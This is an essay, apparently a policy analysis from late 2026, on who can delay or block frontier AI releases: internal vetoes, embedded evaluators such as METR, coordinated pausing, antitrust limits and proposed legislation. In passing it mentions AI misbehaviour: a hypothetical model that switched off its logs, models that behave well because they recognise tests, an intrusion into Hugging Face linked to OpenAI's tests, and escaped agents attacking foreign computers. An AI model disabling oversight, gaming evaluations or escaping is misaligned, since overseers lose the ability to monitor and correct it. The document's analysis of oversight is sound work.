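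NASA's records already contained better evidence. The discussion of temperature had focused on flights with damaged O-rings. These had occurred in both cold and warm weather, so there seemed to be no pattern. The Commission also looked at the flights without damage, and found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Someone could have made this comparison in a few hours, but the engineers were trying to make their case overnight.

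The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found no evidence that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, and each time they had analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flown again. She called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 Thiokol's own engineers had approved many such flights, so their sudden objection to launching looked inconsistent. The managers followed NASA's usual rules, which required numerical evidence and gave little weight to an experienced engineer's unease.

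The two accounts imply different remedies. If managers gave way to a customer's pressure, the veto should belong to someone the customer cannot pressure. But if everyone had gradually come to accept the damage, an independent manager with the same training would have accepted it too, and NASA needed someone who had not been there as the standard fell. Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch well but is less convincing about the last evening, when several engineers plainly had not accepted the risk. AI developers' standards could fall in the same way if they judge each model mainly against its predecessor, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

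### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is weak, whoever has to prove their case usually loses. In the earlier invented meeting about the model that switched off its logs, two more weeks of tests were worthwhile if they had more than a 2% chance of finding a $2 billion fault. If the safety team had to show that such a fault was more likely than not, the company would release the model even at a 40% chance, 20 times the level at which it should wait.

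If a developer demanded full proof of safety from the team that wants to release, it would release nothing or would soon start to accept bad proofs. Testers can show with 95% confidence that a fault affects fewer than 1 run in 1,000 if they see about 3,000 runs without it. But they cannot do this for a fault they have not thought of, or for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

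A workable rule can require less evidence for a short delay than for a release. Anyone who wants a short delay should need only a specific worry that testers can check. The team that wants to release should then have to answer that worry, to a standard written down before the model existed. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch in 1986 had a specific worry, and waiting a few days for warmer weather would have given them enough time to examine it.

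### Who can say no inside the companies?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to follow the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's safety and security committee could also delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

At Anthropic, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy left the final judgment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. When Anthropic held back models in November 2026, Amodei announced the delays as the company's own decision, and CyberScoop's account mentions no outsider requiring them.

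Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer about who decides. A model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds may go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case for its safety adequate. The framework lists several internal councils that might be involved but names no individual who is accountable for the decision.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a test for such arrangements. A company should be able to name the person who is responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement began, report a number that others can check (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge), and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Naming a committee or a job title is not enough. None of the three companies' rules meet this test, although OpenAI and Anthropic do identify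 the office responsible.

Formal power can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Although the dispute was not about a particular release, it may make boards hesitate to overrule a popular chief executive. A board also needs to hear about objections before a release. NASA's senior officials had the authority to stop the Challenger launch but did not know about the objections to it.

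### What can embedded evaluators do?

Embedded evaluators can report bad news without going through a developer's managers. In September 2026, Amodei promised them access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. By mid-October, six people from METR had equipment and workspace at Anthropic. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, they had almost the same access to the company's tools and systems as its own risk assessment team.

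Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. It argues that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic nonetheless pays Accenture for its work (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), and it has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

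None of these evaluators can block a release. The comparison with banks is weak here, because a bank supervisor has the legal power to order a bank to stop. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to the people it assesses. METR had itself disclosed those ties, and that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies.

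Publication is therefore the evaluators' main power, and the companies have tried to limit it. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about their trade secrets, and measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work. Another person told Reuters that outsiders may need information a company considers secret in order to judge a risk.

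Under the terms METR eventually worked with, Anthropic may remove non-public information from a report but cannot veto METR's overall conclusions about risk. METR may disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of these terms. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

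Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That fear is reasonable in a race, but the redactions make it hard for readers to check the result. One published benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and readers mostly have to trust METR about which is closer to the truth. The problem is worse because, as Cotra points out, the methods are unsettled, and experts who disagree about how to measure a danger need to see one another's evidence.

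Publication was still useful, because the public learned from METR's review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had called it plausible that AI was more than doubling the speed of research. In May, METR (2026) also wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. This criticism counts against the charge that METR is too friendly to criticise the company, but not against the charge that it is powerless.

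A review may be published too late to stop a release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but it appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If METR had found a serious danger and said so only then, the warning would have come after the models were first used. An evaluator inside the company can warn managers privately much sooner, but they can still go ahead with the release.

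OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four organisations, including METR, to carry out a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four were well chosen but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Can employees object safely?

Employees are usually the first to know of a problem. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

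OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose what the three researchers had done.

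The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

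Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have broken a rule on confidential material while doing work OpenAI had assigned him. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell, and each side has an interest in its own version. The fear expressed in the letter that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR did not come true, since METR was among the assessors in November.

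The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. A researcher who does not know which act Korbak was dismissed for may avoid every act that resembles it, including a frank conversation with an evaluator. OpenAI could have reduced this risk without publishing anything sensitive by letting somebody outside its management examine the evidence and report whether the dismissals were justified. As another protection, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording every objection but showing the objector's name only to an outside supervisor. They cite Toyota, where any production-line worker may pull a cord to stop the line without fear of punishment.

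### How many people should have a veto?

Giving more people a veto stops more dangerous releases but also delays more harmless ones. Suppose 1 in 20 proposed releases is dangerous and would cause $2 billion in damage, while delaying a harmless one costs $40 million. Each person with a veto independently stops 60% of dangerous releases and 5% of harmless ones.

| People with a veto | Dangerous releases stopped | Harmless releases delayed | Expected loss per proposed release |
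|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | $42 million |
| 2 | 84% | 10% | $20 million |
| 4 | 97% | 19% | $10 million |
| 10 | 99.99% | 40% | $15 million |

In this calculation, four people do much better than one, but ten do worse than four. It assumes that everyone checks as carefully in a group as alone. If each of the four trusts the others to read the test results, and so stops only 20% of dangerous releases, together they stop 59%, slightly fewer than one careful person would. They would also find it easier to blame one another afterwards, which is partly why Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner for every decision. Four people who all rely on the same flawed test report are also no more independent than two radars with a shared fault.

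Too many vetoes can also bring an institution to a halt. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had agreed. Between 1733 and 1763 only one session passed any laws, and foreign governments bribed deputies to block legislation. A developer with dozens of veto-holders might face similar paralysis, or its executives might start to bypass the people who could object.

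Much of that harm came from vetoes that were final and needed no reason. A developer could instead let any of three or four people, including an embedded evaluator, hold a release for two weeks by stating a concern in writing. The release would then go ahead unless the board extended the hold, and any director who voted to proceed would sign a written answer to the concern. One mistaken objection would cost $40 million in the example, and no one person could block a model indefinitely. Such a rule would have let Boisjoly delay the Challenger launch the night before, without convincing Mulloy.

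## Can rivals and governments make delay mutual?

Rivals each lose much less by delaying if they all delay together. But as of December 2026, the main agreement among American developers, an accord signed at the White House, is voluntary and does not require anyone to pause. Competition law discourages the companies from promising one another more. Congress could avoid that problem by ordering a delay itself, though it cannot order Chinese developers to join.

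### Why waiting together costs less

In the earlier example of a developer with a two-week lead, waiting two weeks avoided $100 million of expected harm but cost $190 million, of which $150 million came from the risk that the rival would release first. If the rival waits for the same two weeks, it cannot overtake during the delay. The cost of waiting then falls to $40 million, and waiting leaves the developer $60 million better off.

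The developer may still be tempted to break the agreement. Suppose that releasing while the rival waits would gain it the $150 million that the rival loses. Compared with both releasing now, its results would be:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +$60 million | −$90 million |
| Developer releases | +$150 million | $0 |

The developer does better by releasing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release, although both would be better off if both waited. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry's position this way. A penalty of more than $90 million for breaking an agreement to wait would make both wait. If going first were worth less than $60 million, they would wait without any agreement.

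A shared delay can also do more good than one developer's delay. In the earlier example, defenders repairing their software during a 12-week delay had only a 20% chance of finishing in time if attackers could find a substitute model in two weeks on average. The chance would be 78% if every developer of a comparable model held back, so that no substitute appeared.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a single company would accomplish little by pausing. He notes that in 2023 an open letter with tens of thousands of signatories asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months, and none did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused alone, so a short pause is feasible, but neither pause lasted close to six months.

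### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out a detailed plan for a shared delay. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
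3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

The four versions of the plan differ mainly in who enforces it:

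| Version | Who makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | A regulator | The regulator |

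Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would protect society and what developers might accept, but they eventually want a legal requirement. Under a contract, a developer could still choose to pay the penalty and carry on.

Alaga and Schuett leave open which models count as "similar", which affects who would have to pause. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. Under a broad definition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might have had to stop work on their own best models that day, but under a narrow one they could have pointed to a difference in design and continued.

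A shared trigger also means that one developer's false alarm pauses all the others. If four developers each run ten tests a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause within a year is 55%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each failure would cut that to under 2%, but the other developers would stop slightly later.

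Developers could also abuse the trigger. A company that is behind might want a pause so it can catch up, and one that is ahead might falsely report a danger to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing and protection for whistleblowers as remedies. They also warn that developers might keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ends.

Their plan depends on developers keeping model weights private, because nobody can restrict access to weights that others have downloaded. That was a smaller problem in 2023. They thought fears about China were overblown, partly because they believed Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models. But by December 2026, a Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind the best public closed models. Their other two reasons, that pauses would be too short for China to catch up and that export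 controls limit its supply of chips, have held up better.

### Would competition law forbid it?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anti-competitive agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements automatically, including most in which competitors limit what they produce. Felstead argues that a pause is this kind of agreement, because competitors would agree not to develop and sell products.

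The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A contract among developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still reduce what the others could sell. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

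Safety may not be an accepted defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient about a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Antitrust damages are triple the loss, so customers who proved that a pause had cost them $500 million could collect $1.5 billion.

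Federal officials could reduce the antitrust risk by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and some respondents have asked for protection for safety work. But federal guidance cannot stop a state attorney general from suing. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He does not want a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

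Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make their commitments independently and let an auditor tell the others about failed tests, so that competitors never discuss their plans with one another.

### What the developers' own staff asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark,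 Chris Olah and Ben Mann also signed (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The statement had more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

The signatories wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

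The signatories risked little, because the statement bound nobody. But it showed that senior people at four competitors wanted a way to slow down, which is useful evidence for developers that have to guess what their rivals would do. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Pachocki went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are "shared safety bars", standards that every developer must meet before it continues. He wants these standards to grow out of the companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and to become widely mandatory. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

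Shared standards would stop developers from using a rival's weaker standards as an excuse, as their own policies allow. But shared standards would need a measurement that everyone trusts, and Pachocki reports that one of OpenAI's main methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He wants governments to solve the problem of competitive pressure, which also affects his own company. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that the field as a whole should greatly speed up research.

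### What each government design does to the clock

Governments can delay a release by requiring approval, set a minimum wait, or leave the schedule alone and require more checks. The designs under discussion at the end of 2026 differ in all these respects:

| Design | Effect on timing | Power to stop a model | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release testing | Depends on how long officials take | No licensing law, but the government has used export controls | Voluntary |
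| White House accord | No wait before release | None | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Time for independent evaluation | Government could block dangerous models | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | No release until approval | Regulator could refuse approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use and release, and possible limits on the speed of progress | Commerce Secretary could block a release | Discussion draft |
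| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days before a model may help build better ones | Government could block releases, training and internal use | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of reaching a computing threshold, but no wait for approval | European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Law in force |

American officials already influence release dates without a licensing law. Besides suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they caused OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Nolan describes this system as having few rules and little transparency. It can provide extra time in an emergency, but it doesn't make delay mutual, because one developer may wait for weeks while a rival releases a similar model. Developers also can't plan their testing around a wait they can't predict.

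On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the name Trump now uses for AI. The signatories agreed that companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding.

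In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits it with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set the accord's first deadlines, agreeing on dates for four goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). These deadlines make the companies' promises easier to check, but four weeks is not long to find a good auditor, and no company has to delay a model while it searches for one.

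The three bills in Congress would do more. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the first version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, was meant in July to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

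Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. They would gain less by cutting tests short, since they could not sell the model until the regulator approved it. But a licence delays each company separately, so a slow review could leave a careful developer waiting while customers go to a rival whose last model is already approved. Companies could also still use unapproved models internally unless the licence requirement covered that use.

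The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a shared delay. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit the resources companies put into development. If every company had the same limit, none would fall behind the others by obeying it.

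The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be more than 20 times as long by the time the rules took effect. Congress also has to pass the bill first. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on three other AI proposals, from Senators Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

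Amodei has also asked for a stronger government role. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed giving the government power to block or reverse their release. The power would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He wanted safeguards against political favouritism. By November, he had extended the proposal to internal training and use, with a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

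The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 computing operations in training. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the law adds no fixed delay. But the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales. For a company with sales of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

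### How could anyone detect a broken pause?

A ban on releases is easy to check, because customers notice a new product. A ban on training is much harder to check from outside, because a data centre uses a great deal of electricity whether it is training a model or running one for customers. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, and they would have the same trouble classifying the work as under a cap on research computing.

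Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any slowdown. Alaga and Schuett suggest further checks. An auditor could compare a fingerprint of the tested model's weights with the version a computing provider is running, or compare the two versions' answers to secret questions. Cloud companies could also write pauses into their contracts and cut off any developer that didn't pause.

Employees might be the best source of evidence that a company has broken a pause, at least for now. Suppose 50 people know about a forbidden training run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given month. The chance that at least one of them reports it that month is 64%. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 10%. Automated research makes a pause more urgent, but it also removes many of the people who could reveal a violation.

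Penalties must be larger when violations are harder to detect. The developer in the first example would keep its word only if cheating would lose it more than $90 million on average, so if inspectors would catch only 30% of violations, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million. Models by Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that rivals can keep to a shared pace only if they discover cheating soon enough. An agreement should also require someone to investigate an accusation before the other developers restart, or a false report could end a pause that everyone was observing.

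### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a smaller step. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House described moves to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the moves in a footnote to his November essay.

A hotline could help if AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked computers in China. Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate and have little time to decide how to respond. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, but this would help only if Chinese officials believed them, a weakness the nuclear hotlines shared.

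The official calling on an incident hotline would also have to know what had happened. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could have honestly denied any involvement during those days. Developers therefore need to trace their agents quickly and tell their government at once. The hotline would not show whether either country was secretly training a more powerful model, but officials who already talk regularly might find it easier to agree on inspections.

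### Slow down, pause or stop?

Amodei wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. He thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment goes wrong. He would start with embedded evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments while keeping export controls on chips.

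This position has changed somewhat. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It added that the terms of such a pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". By November, Amodei opposed a pause unless safe AI proved impossible.

If the United States slows AI development alone, its lead limits how much delay it can gain before China catches up. Suppose it is nine months ahead, in the middle of Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months, and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 18 months, in which the United States has made nine months' progress instead of 18. That is a delay of nine months, and a gentler or sharper slowdown would give the same result. If export controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, slowing to half speed gives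 a delay of 18 months. Amodei's hope for an extra "year or two" therefore depends on the controls working, on Chinese developers slowing down too, or on the American lead being longer than he thinks.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter, so they think a deal with China is probably necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

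That plan uses up part of the lead before anyone knows whether a deal is possible. With a nine-month lead, six months of failed negotiations would leave three. But Chinese leaders have little reason to trust a country that asks them to stop while it continues. Which plan is better depends on how long alignment will take and whether China would agree to inspections, and nobody has good evidence on either.

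Häggström rejects slowing AI development as a substitute for stopping it. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei's plan amounts to slowing to 50, but a driver who cannot see the edge should stop. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

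Others object to slowing down at all, or to who would control a slowdown. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must stay well ahead of China, partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to deal with safety problems. His argument supports using some of the lead for safety at a critical moment, but not giving it up early. Pachocki wants slowdowns but also sees a case for training better models quickly, because defenders will need them against other people's AI.

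The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths. If a year's delay held back a treatment that would save 100,000 people a year, those 100,000 people would die. If the same delay lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, it would save about 800,000 lives on average. Andreessen considers fears of extinction from AI irrational, so he would not accept the 800,000 figure, and nobody can measure it.

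Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that would favour it over smaller companies. Alaga and Schuett also worry about capture, but they expect large developers to use their influence to weaken the rules. Both could happen. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic or Google but could ruin a start-up. The original FRONTIER Act reduced that danger by making its requirements depend on a developer's size. A pause raises a different problem, because it preserves the market shares of whoever is ahead when it begins, even if the companies that asked for it were sincere.
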